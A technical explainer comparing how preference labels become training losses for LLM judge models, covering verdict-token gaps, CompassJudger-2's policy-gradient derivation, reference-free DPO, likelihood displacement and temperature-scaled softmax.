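# Turning a Preference Label into a Training Loss for AI Judges: DPO, Temperature-Scaled Softmax and Margin Losses Compared

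## How a judge model is trained and where the preference gap is measured

A judge model is a language model that evaluates text, usually the output of other language models. In the pairwise form, it takes a question and two answers and outputs which answer is better, often after generating an analysis of both. Developers use judges to score chat models on benchmarks, to label preference data for training other models, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the practice to the cost of human preference data, which led researchers to give an existing model much the same instructions they would have given a human labeller. An ordinary chat model can serve as a judge, but a trained judge has been trained further on pairs with known correct verdicts.

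That record, the preference label, marks only which of two answers is better. Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model does better and that an algorithm can use to work out how to adjust the model. The mapping function converts the label and the model's probabilities into a loss at the verdict. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried three mapping functions on the same judge: a logistic loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a softmax with a temperature, and a hinge-style loss with a margin. Each works on the gap, the amount by which the model favours the right verdict over the wrong one.

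### From a prompt to a verdict token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 if the token is certain to come next and more negative for less likely tokens. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

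Suppose a user asks how many days February 2028 has. Answer A gives 29, answer B gives 28, and the label marks A as better. The judge receives the question, both answers and a set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to state the user's demand, describe the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, write out its reasoning and then choose. The model card for OpenCompass' *CompassJudger-2* specifies that the choice be written as "Choice", followed by "Model A" or "Model B". The judge writes that 2028 is a leap year, that A is right and that B has missed the extra day, then writes "Choice" and "Model". The next token, called the verdict token, has to be "A" or "B".

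Say the model gives "A" a probability of 0.95 at that position and "B" a probability of 0.05. The log-probabilities are −0.051 and −2.996, and the gap is

Δ = log p(A) − log p(B) = −0.051 − (−2.996) ≈ 2.94.

The difference between the two logits is also 2.94, because the softmax divides both terms by the same sum. This gap is the logarithm of the odds, here 19 to 1. A gap of zero means the two verdicts are equally likely. If the label had marked B as the better answer, the same output would have a gap of −2.94. When the probabilities of the two verdicts sum to 1, the probability of the right one is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where σ is the logistic function.

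In real vocabularies, more than one token may spell the same verdict (with or without a leading space, for instance). For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of every token that expresses "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. Real gaps can also be far larger than 2.94. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents that uses language models as yes-or-no verifiers, most of one model's verdicts were so lopsided that the losing word fell outside the 100 most likely tokens. An audit of 153 judgments recovered the exact probabilities, and the median for the losing verdict was 10^−10, a gap of about 23.

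It also matters where in the judge's output the gap is measured. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares two readings of each verdict from five small open models, one from the logits of the first token and one from the text after the model had written up to 500 tokens. Three Qwen3 models would not have started with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On these 924 pairs, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time and the verdict in the finished text 47.5% of the time. Even when a judge did start with a letter, it chose the other one after reasoning on up to 5.5% of pairs. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so reading the first token mainly distorts measurements of bias. Still, for a judge that reasons before it decides, training should act on the gap after the reasoning.

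Written reasoning may also change what the verdict token's probabilities measure. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking a judge's single most likely judgment with averaging its possible judgments, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging did better in 92 of 120 cases. With averaging, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. A likely explanation is that once a judge has written "A is right and B is wrong", that text largely determines the verdict, so the verdict probabilities reflect less of the judge's uncertainty about the answers.

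### Cross-entropy and the learning signal

The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability the model gave to the correct next token. In the February example, the loss is 0.051 with A as the right verdict and would be 3.00 with B. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of the model's adjustable weights, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies cross-entropy to every token of an example text, with the model predicting each token from the text as written up to that point.

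The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is enough to compare mapping functions. The size of this slope is the learning signal, which measures how strongly one example affects the model's update. For cross-entropy with two possible verdicts, it equals one minus the probability of the right verdict. That gives 0.05 at a gap of 2.94, 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.95 at a gap of −2.94. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore already gives wrong verdicts a stronger learning signal than right ones, and it is the baseline for evaluating any other mapping.

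### Three places to measure a gap

The gap in the example is between two verdict tokens that follow the same reasoning. Measuring it requires only one written judgment, with the verdict at a known position, and the label. Nobody has to write a wrong judgment, because the model's output at that position already includes a probability for the wrong token. However, if the reasoning favors A, the loss compares "A" with "B" after the text has already made "A" the likely verdict. A larger gap then mostly means that the verdict follows from the reasoning, so the loss does little to correct a judge whose reasoning is wrong.

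Other researchers measure the gap between two whole written judgments, one that reaches the right verdict and one that does not. The gap is the summed log-probability of all tokens in the right judgment minus the same sum for the wrong one. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called Con-J this way in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. They argue that a model trained to imitate correct judgments may simply learn their shared phrasing. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" is correct for one prompt, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for another. Contrasting a right judgment with a wrong one for the same prompt concentrates the training signal on the part that differs.

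Training pairs are hard to collect because every prompt needs both a correct and an incorrect judgment. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgments per prompt from the model they were about to train. All eight often agreed, so they also prompted the model with a hint naming the better answer, once truthfully and once falsely, to get one judgment of each kind. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) drew its pairs mainly from questions on which GPT-4o had failed to give consistent and correct judgments. The baselines in *J4R* (2025) used 20 judgments per prompt from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When all 20 agreed, the prompt stayed in the training set but asked for a verdict without reasoning, which makes the gap between whole judgments nearly the same as the gap between verdict tokens. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which studies a model that checks actions in graphical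 interfaces from screenshots, took five samples for each of 880 inputs and obtained 559 valid pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced none.

A sum over hundreds of tokens also includes differences unrelated to the verdict. If two 200-token judgments have average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.32 per token, their totals are −60 and −64, a gap of 4. If the wrong judgment runs to 250 tokens at the same average, its total drops to −80 and the gap grows to 20, though the judge's confidence in its verdict is no higher. Ye and colleagues measure both totals relative to those from a frozen copy of the starting model, so every gap starts training at zero.

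Scalar reward models provide a third kind of gap, without writing a verdict. Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one number for a question and an answer. The model scores each answer separately, and the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert presents as the usual basis for training, the probability that the preferred answer is better is σ of this gap, so a gap of 2.94 again means 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the gap nor the probability. Each training example needs only a question, two answers and a label, with no written judgments, which is less than the other methods require. The output is also more limited than theirs because the model gives no reasons for its scores.

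The same mapping functions can work on any of these gaps, but a gap that is large for verdict tokens may be trivial for whole judgments, and a setting that suits one does not suit the other. CompassJudger-2 uses the gap between verdict tokens.

### How CompassJudger-2 builds its data

Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, started from the Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Part of their training data came from public datasets that already included written critiques. They treated critiques from before October 2024 as outdated, because older models such as ChatGPT had written many of them. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite these and kept a rewritten judgment only if its verdict agreed with the human label. For the newer critiques, they varied the prompts using templates from public evaluation sets.

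Public reward-model data, by contrast, has labels but no critiques, so the team used rejection sampling. The 72B model wrote judgments for each pair, with eight candidates per prompt, and the team discarded those whose verdict contradicted the label.

They added two kinds of synthetic data. For the first, the 72B model judged answers to knowledge tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, and the team checked its verdicts against the answer key. For the second, the 72B model chose between chat answers in contrasting styles according to a stated preference. The team also included general instruction data to preserve the model's other abilities.

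This kind of filter checks only the verdict, so with two options, a guess passes half the time. *Q-Reflector* likewise warns that a correct verdict in its own filtered data does not guarantee a correct explanation. The filter also drops some hard prompts. If the sampling model is right only 20% of the time on a prompt, the chance that all eight candidates fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

### From a reward to a loss

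The judging prompt x contains both answers, y is a whole written judgment, k is the position of the verdict in y, and v⁺ is the right verdict. The derivation starts with a reward R(y), which is 1 if the token at position k is v⁺ and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the average reward over judgments that the model itself writes, which equals its probability of reaching the right verdict.

A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope of its own. The policy gradient gets around this with the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, where ∇ stands for the gradient. It turns the slope of the average reward, J, into an average that one can estimate from samples:

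∇J = E[ R(y) · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ].

In practice one lets the model write judgments, raises the probability of every token in those that end correctly, and ignores the rest.

Zhang and colleagues then drop every term of the sum except the one at the verdict, on the ground that the reward depends only on the token there. What remains is

L_PG = −E[ log p(v⁺ | x, reasoning) ].

This step is less rigorous than they present it. The reward depends only on the verdict token, but that token depends on the reasoning before it, so a judge could also earn more reward by reasoning better. A full policy gradient keeps the terms for the reasoning tokens. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant way to train judges as reinforcement learning that credits every token of a judgment according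 to the final verdict. Omitting the reasoning terms hurts CompassJudger-2 less than one might expect, because a separate SFT loss also raises the probability of the reasoning.

The last step replaces the average over the model's own judgments with an average over the filtered ones. For N prompts with M surviving judgments each,

L_PG = −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(v⁺ᵢ | xᵢ, reasoning ᵢⱼ).

Ordinary SFT pairs each verdict with one fixed piece of reasoning. The stated reason for varying the reasoning is that several different explanations for the same verdict better approximate the model's overall probability of judging correctly.

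By this point, however, the policy gradient has become supervised learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the policy gradient with the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both average the gradient of a log-probability, but the policy gradient averages over text that the current model writes, with each term multiplied by a reward, while SFT averages over a fixed set of texts. CompassJudger-2 trains on reasoning that the 72B model generated before training began, and every reward equals 1 after filtering. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) identifies ordinary SFT as a special case of reward-weighted training under these conditions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) likewise gives correct outputs a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0 in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) writes the loss for that method as standard cross-entropy on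 the filtered set.

Sampling from the model in training would not fully restore the original aim either. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that drawing answers until a set number are correct, then fine-tuning on the correct ones, follows the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. The logarithm divides each prompt's gradient by the model's success rate on that prompt, so a prompt the model gets right 10% of the time has its gradient multiplied by 10, and one it gets right 90% of the time by only 1.1.

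### Why the function at the verdict matters

Zhang and colleagues apply the SFT loss to the same filtered judgments and add the two losses together: L_total = L_SFT + L_PG. SFT covers every token, and the verdict is one of them. After filtering, the verdict token in every surviving judgment is v⁺, so the SFT loss already contains the term −log p(v⁺ | x, reasoning). The policy-gradient loss consists of exactly this term. Adding it counts the verdict twice:

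L_total = −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Σ over t ≠ k of log p(yₜ | …) + 2 log p(v⁺ | …) ].

Doubling the verdict token's weight raises its share of the total from 1 in 300 to 2 in 301 in a 300-token judgment. The learning signal from the verdict also doubles at every gap, from 0.05 to 0.10 at a gap of 2.94 and from 0.95 to 1.90 at −2.94. The relative emphasis on different verdicts therefore stays the same, and a confidently wrong verdict still produces a signal 19 times as large as an equally confident right one.

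To change that, the loss at the verdict needs a different shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the total loss with a function g in that place:

L_total = −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Σ over t ≠ k of log p(yₜ | …) + g(log p(v⁺ | …)) ].

Plain SFT corresponds to g(z) = z, and the sum above corresponds to g(z) = 2z. The paper's three alternative choices of g are the DPO, temperature and margin losses, which differ in how the push varies with the gap.

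The paper does not make clear whether these losses replace the ordinary cross-entropy at the verdict or are added to it. The formula has only g at that position, and the main text presents the three losses as approximations of g, which suggests replacement. The appendix defines g as the ordinary log-probability plus a function f of that log-probability, which suggests addition, but it also presents the three losses as approximations of all of g. The experiments compare a baseline "without policy gradient loss" with models that use one, which also suggests addition. The notation does not resolve the question, because g takes only the right verdict's log-probability as input, while the DPO and margin losses also need the wrong verdict's.

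The two readings can lead to very different training. With the DPO loss at the strength Zhang and colleagues chose, the learning signal at a gap of zero is 0.05 if that loss is used alone and 0.55 if it is added to ordinary cross-entropy. The OpenCompass model card includes code for running the judge but not for training it, so it doesn't show which reading is correct.

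## The DPO mapping: a logistic loss on the gap

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) began as a method for training chat models, where the two options in a pair are whole answers to a user. At the time, developers first trained a scalar reward model on human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model until its answers scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages. CompassJudger-2 uses the paper's final formula but applies it to one token and leaves out the reference model, so only part of the original reasoning applies.

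### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

The two-stage process aims for a high reward, with a penalty for changing the model too much:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref ).

Here x is the prompt, y is text written by the model p, and r is the reward. The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the model, made before this training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x) over the texts p writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual text on which the reward model is unreliable.

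Both parts are averages over the same texts, so they combine into one:

−β · E[ log p(y | x) − log( p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The product in the second logarithm becomes a probability distribution after division by its sum over all possible texts, Z(x):

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals −β · KL( p ‖ p* ) + β log Z(x). Training cannot change the second term, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*. So the best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

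Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts, the reference model gives "A" 60% and "B" 40%, and the reward is 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × e ≈ 1.63 and 0.4, so the best model gives "A" 80%. With β = 5 it gives "A" only 65%, and with β = 0.1 it gives "A" 99.997%. The best model's gap is the reference model's gap plus (r⁺ − r⁻)/β, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred options.

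For long texts, Z(x) is out of reach because it sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one text beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both texts answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. The rest needs only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training in place of p* and taking minus the log of the Bradley-Terry probability gives the DPO loss. With Δ for the gap of the model in training and Δ_ref for the reference model's gap on the same pair, it is

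L_DPO = −log σ( β(Δ − Δ_ref) ).

### What β does

The gradient of this loss is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ( −β(Δ − Δ_ref) ) · [ ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x) ].

A training step therefore raises the log-probability of the preferred text y⁺ and lowers that of the dispreferred text y⁻. The factor in front, β · σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)), is the learning signal, and it is largest for pairs that the model ranks most wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

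β affects the signal in two ways. It caps the signal, since σ is never more than 1, and in this respect it acts partly like a step size. It also sets how quickly the signal fades as the gap grows. The table gives the signal when the reference gap is zero.

| Gap Δ | Probability of the right verdict | Signal at β = 1 | Signal at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.073 |
| −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.057 |
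| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.027 |

At β = 1, a pair has almost no effect on training once the judge is confident and right. At β = 0.1, every pair has a weak effect, and a pair with a gap of 10 still has more than half the effect of a pair with a gap of zero.

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested five values of β, from 0.01 to 0.7, with a reference model. They further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 pairs in which the answers had to be based on supplied documents. The smallest β gave the best score on a specialist benchmark, 55.6%, with little loss of general judging ability. This fits the original meaning of β, since a smaller value penalises divergence from the reference model less and so lets the judge specialise further.

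### The reference model as a margin for each example

The loss depends on Δ − Δ_ref, so the reference model in effect sets a different target for every pair. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe DPO as a soft version of a margin loss whose required gap is Δ_ref, with the soft version approaching a hinge for very large β. If the reference model already prefers the wrong option, the required gap is negative.

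If the reference model gives the right verdict on a pair only 5% of the time, then Δ_ref = −2.94, and with β = 1 training starts with a loss of 0.69 and a signal of 0.5. By the time the gap has risen to −1, the loss and the signal have both fallen to 0.13, yet the judge still gives the right verdict only 27% of the time. At a gap of zero, the signal is just 0.05. Without a reference model, the signal would be 0.73 at a gap of −1 and 0.5 at zero. On easy pairs, the reference model instead strengthens the initial signal. A pair that the starting model gets right 95% of the time also begins with a signal of 0.5, whereas plain cross-entropy would give 0.05.

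Yang and colleagues call the range between Δ_ref and zero the "undesirable solution space", because a model there has improved on the reference but still prefers the wrong option. They show that even the ideal solution has a positive gap only if Δ_ref is greater than −(r⁺ − r⁻)/β. In the example, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the ideal gap is −2.94 + 1 = −1.94. With β = 0.1 it is 7.06, so a small β makes the problem much rarer.

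They conclude that DPO matches reinforcement learning with a reward model only when this condition holds. That seems too strong. Z(x) cancels regardless of which option p* prefers, and if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for the penalised reward objective. With a bad reference, both methods can leave the gap on the wrong side of zero because both keep the model close to that reference. Their warning that a falling DPO loss does not mean the verdicts have become correct still holds. Their remedy adds a positive margin to the loss. On the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6%, but they did not test it on judges.

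Judges are often trained with a bad reference model. Ye and colleagues trained the judge Con-J on pairs of whole judgments, and its starting model chose the right answer in only 53.6% of their creative-writing test pairs.

### The version in CompassJudger-2

Zhang and colleagues drop the reference model and compare only the two verdict tokens, after the same written reasoning. With v⁻ for the wrong verdict, their loss is

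L = −log σ( β · log[ p(v⁺ | x, reasoning) / p(v⁻ | x, reasoning) ] ) = −log σ(βΔ).

In at least one machine-readable copy of the paper, the DPO formula has the right verdict in both the numerator and the denominator. The wrong verdict must belong in the denominator, because otherwise the ratio would always be 1, the loss would stay at log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the model would learn nothing from it. The accompanying text also describes a loss that makes the right verdict more likely and the wrong one less likely, and the margin formula in the same table has a separate symbol for the wrong verdict.

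Leaving out the reference model is the same as using one that assigns both verdicts equal probability on every pair, so Δ_ref is always zero. The loss then depends on whether the verdict is right, not on progress since the start of training. This removes the problem of negative targets. It also removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so β no longer has its original meaning and only shapes the learning signal.

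A reference model is also less useful at a verdict token than on whole judgments, where it removes most of the gap that comes from length alone. "A" and "B" are single tokens after identical text, so there is no length difference to correct.

Without a reference model, the DPO mapping differs from the baseline cross-entropy loss only in the value of β and in ignoring every token except "A" and "B". If those two tokens hold all the probability, −log σ(Δ) equals −log p(v⁺), so β = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy.

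Zhang and colleagues chose β = 0.1, which was also the default in the original DPO experiments on whole responses. Gaps between whole responses can shift by tens of units during training, and β = 0.1 scales them down to a range where σ still varies. For a gap between two tokens, the same setting makes the push nearly equal for right and wrong verdicts. A verdict that is wrong with 95% confidence gets a push of 0.057 and one that is right with 95% confidence gets 0.043, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 19 for cross-entropy. If this loss replaces cross-entropy at the verdict, the push on a confidently wrong verdict drops from 0.95 to 0.057. If the two losses are added, it rises slightly to 1.01. On the benchmarks, the DPO version averaged slightly below the baseline.

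### DPO on whole judgments

Most judges trained with DPO learn from pairs of whole judgments, and the loss scales the gradient of every token in both texts by the same factor. Training can therefore change the reasoning as well as the verdict, but most of the tokens have little to do with which answer is better.

In the conference version of the Con-J paper, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), removing the hints about the better answer lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0% to 77.4% on maths, probably because many prompts no longer yielded a pair. Con-J's loss is DPO with a reference model, plus an SFT term on the correct judgment with a weight of one millionth. Ye and colleagues kept the weight this low because all their judgments share a fixed template, and a stronger SFT term would quickly reinforce that template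 at the expense of the judging.

They also trained a version that outputs only the verdict. The preferred and rejected texts in each of its training pairs differ in essentially one token, so it is the closest test of applying DPO to the verdict alone, although it keeps the reference model and gives its verdict without reasoning first. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the full Con-J: 72.6% against 72.4% on creative writing, 84.1% against 85.0% on maths, and 71.0% against 70.1% on code. The reasoning helped when the training data was misleading. After both judges were trained on maths pairs in which the better answer was always padded with a repetitive summary, they were tested on ordinary pairs whose better answer was not the longer one. The verdict-only judge was right on 47.1% of these, and the judge that wrote out its reasoning was right on 58.7%.

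Wang and colleagues at Salesforce worked on a much larger scale, with 680,000 pairs and models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 20 judgments per prompt and sorted these by whether the verdict matched the label. About 70% of the final pairs contrast two complete judgments. Another 15% contain the same judgments with the reasoning removed, so that training acts directly on the verdict. In the remaining 15%, the model receives a correct judgment and has to reconstruct the answers that were judged. The original answers are the preferred text, and a smaller model's reconstruction is the dispreferred text.

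Their loss also includes an SFT term on the preferred text, divided by the combined length of that text and the prompt. They reason that a judgment with the correct verdict is close to an ideal answer and therefore worth imitating, while DPO alone suits data where the preferred text is only the better of two.

Removing the verdict-only pairs lowered the 8B judge's average accuracy on seven pairwise benchmarks from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote out its reasoning in these tests. Removing the reconstruction task lowered it by only 0.6 points. Training directly on the verdict therefore seems to add something that training on whole judgments does not, which supports the basic idea behind CompassJudger-2.

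*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* trains its RISE-Judge models first with SFT, to teach them the style of a judgment, and then with DPO, to make their verdicts more accurate.

### SFT and DPO on the same data

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 pairs of legal answers, once with SFT on the preferred answers and once with DPO on both answers, keeping the learning rate, number of passes through the data and other settings the same. The model ranks two answers by the probability it gives each, without writing a verdict, so it learns a gap between the probabilities of whole answers.

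On ContextualJudgeBench, a general test of answers based on supplied documents, SFT reached 60.3% and DPO reached 72.7%. On the team's own legal test, SFT reached 58.3% and DPO reached 91.7%. The next table lists these results with the ablations of the two judges.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Before training | SFT only | DPO only | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, creative writing (Ye and colleagues) | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
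| Con-J, maths | 63.4 | 64.2 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| Con-J, code | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Salesforce 8B judge, seven pairwise benchmarks (Wang and colleagues) | 71.3 | 73.2 | – | 80.9 |
| Ministral-8B, ContextualJudgeBench (Franzone and colleagues) | 56.8 | 60.3 | 72.7 | – |
| Ministral-8B, legal test | 56.4 | 58.3 | 91.7 | – |

DPO beats SFT in every row, usually by a wide margin, but the SFT baselines have weaknesses. Con-J was trained on judgments generated by its own starting model, and a model learns little from imitating text to which it already assigns high probability. Ye and colleagues also list only one learning rate for Con-J, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 120 times lower than CompassJudger-2's. If the SFT-only version used the same rate, it may have learned very little.

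The legal study's SFT loss, as written, averages over both the prompt and the answer. Each prompt contains ten retrieved passages, while the preferred answers in the original data average fewer than 100 tokens. Most of the SFT signal therefore went into predicting the passages. Franzone and colleagues point out that DPO also had an advantage in the scoring, because the test is whether the gap is positive and DPO trains that gap directly.

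Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference. For the main Ministral-8B results, the team averaged three training runs with different random seeds, and the single run they also list is always within 1.2 points of that average. The comparison of SFT and DPO probably rests on a single seed, since the team describes only one trained model of each kind, but the differences are 12 and 33 points. In 138 of the 156 legal test pairs, the choice is between answering and declining for lack of evidence. The team had rewritten refusals in both the training and the test data to balance their length, so some of the gain behind the 91.7% may come from recognising the rewritten text. On two outside tests of US law, DPO training improved the same model by 16.2 and 4.3 points.

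These studies show that training on a wrong judgment or answer alongside the right one helps, but none of them compares DPO with cross-entropy at a single verdict token. At that token, cross-entropy already contains the contrast, because the probabilities sum to 1 and raising the probability of "A" lowers that of "B". The large gains from DPO on whole texts are therefore a poor guide to what the DPO mapping can add in CompassJudger-2.

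### When the gap grows and both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so it can improve while the right option becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

Suppose a judge gives "A" 60%, "B" 30% and all other tokens together 10%, and "A" is right. After some training, "A" has 40%, "B" has 5% and the other tokens have 55%. The gap has grown from 0.69 to 2.08, and the reference-free DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.66 to 0.59. The loss has improved even though the judge now writes something other than "A" or "B" more than half the time.

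Razin and colleagues produced the effect with single tokens. They gave models a statement and asked for a one-word reply saying whether they agreed with it. After SFT on the preferred replies, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a leading space. When the two options were close in meaning, the probability could move to the opposite answer. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

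This happens because of how a model computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state at that position. Training the model to prefer "A" to "B" moves the state in the direction of A's vector minus B's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than A's. "A" and "B" play the same role in a judge's output, so their vectors could well be similar, though none of these studies measured this for judges.

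At a verdict token, the likely result is a format error. A reader would still understand "a" or "Model" followed by a stray space and "A", but a program that looks for an exact string may find no verdict. A displaced token could also start a phrase such as "Both" or "Neither". The reference-free loss doesn't prevent this, because it involves only the two candidate verdicts. Pairs of whole judgments can include such failures. Ye and colleagues counted judgments with no readable verdict as dispreferred, including those cut off at the length limit. They found that the judge's outputs kept getting longer when they didn't do this.

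An SFT term counters displacement because it depends on the probability of the right option. In the example, cross-entropy on "A" rises from 0.51 to 0.92 while the DPO loss falls by only 0.06, so the sum of the two losses rises, which penalizes the change. With "A" at 40%, cross-entropy pushes the logit of "A" up with strength 0.6, compared with 0.045 from the DPO loss. Cross-entropy also pushes down the logit of every other token, including those outside the pair, in proportion to that token's probability.

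The evidence from Con-J is mixed. Without the SFT term, correct judgments became less likely than before training on all three test sets. The drop was largest in maths, the only set where accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 81.3%. It is hard to see how an SFT term with a weight of one millionth could prevent this. If Con-J's β was 0.1, the DPO loss's initial gradient on the correct judgment's log-probability was 50,000 times the SFT term's. Some of the difference may be variation between runs.

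In one test by Razin and colleagues, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs of responses with very similar internal states prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term. But their similarity score cannot help at a verdict token. Both verdicts follow the same text, so the internal states are identical and every pair scores exactly zero.

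For CompassJudger-2, the protection therefore depends on whether the DPO loss is added to ordinary cross-entropy at the verdict or replaces it. If it is added, the cross-entropy keeps probability on the right token. If it replaces cross-entropy there, SFT still trains the judge to write "Choice" and "Model", but no part of the loss directly keeps the next token to "A" or "B". Zhang and colleagues compare the losses only by benchmark score and don't count unreadable verdicts, so we can't tell from their comparison whether displacement occurred.

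## The temperature mapping: cross-entropy on a rescaled softmax

The reference-free DPO loss compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The temperature mapping instead keeps the form of ordinary cross-entropy, but divides the log-probabilities by a constant temperature τ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 5, and applies the softmax again. The effect on a judge depends heavily on which tokens the softmax includes, and their paper does not specify them.

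### The formula and its gradient

With v⁺ for the right verdict, the loss at the verdict position is

L_temp = −log [ e^(log p(v⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(log p(y′)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the competing tokens y′, including v⁺ itself. Since e^(log p/τ) equals p^(1/τ), the formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the total. The results are a second set of probabilities, q, which exist only inside the loss. It makes no difference whether one divides log-probabilities or logits by τ. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show, both give the same softmax, because a token's logit and its log-probability differ by an amount that is the same for every token.

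In the February example, the judge gives "A" 95% and "B" 5%. With τ = 5, raising each probability to the power 1/5 gives 0.990 and 0.549, so q is 64% for "A" and 36% for "B". With τ = 0.5, q is 99.7% for "A" and 0.3% for "B". A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution inside the loss, and one below 1 sharpens it.

The slope of the loss with respect to each token's logit z is

∂L/∂z(v⁺) = −(1 − q(v⁺))/τ for the right verdict,

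∂L/∂z(y′) = q(y′)/τ for every other token.

A training step therefore pushes the right verdict's logit up and the others down, and the pushes sum to zero. The temperature scales all of them by 1/τ and, through q, affects how the downward push is divided among the wrong tokens.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates ordinary cross-entropy with four tokens at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the third being correct. The 40% token receives half of the downward push and the 10% token an eighth. A low temperature concentrates the push on the most probable wrong token, so at τ = 0.5 these shares become 62% and 4%. A high temperature spreads it almost evenly across the wrong tokens, with shares of 37% and 28% at τ = 5.

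### How this differs from sampling and calibration

Temperature is better known for two uses that don't change a model's weights. Users can divide a chat model's logits by a temperature before each token is drawn to make the text more or less varied. Developers also use temperature to calibrate a trained classifier, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

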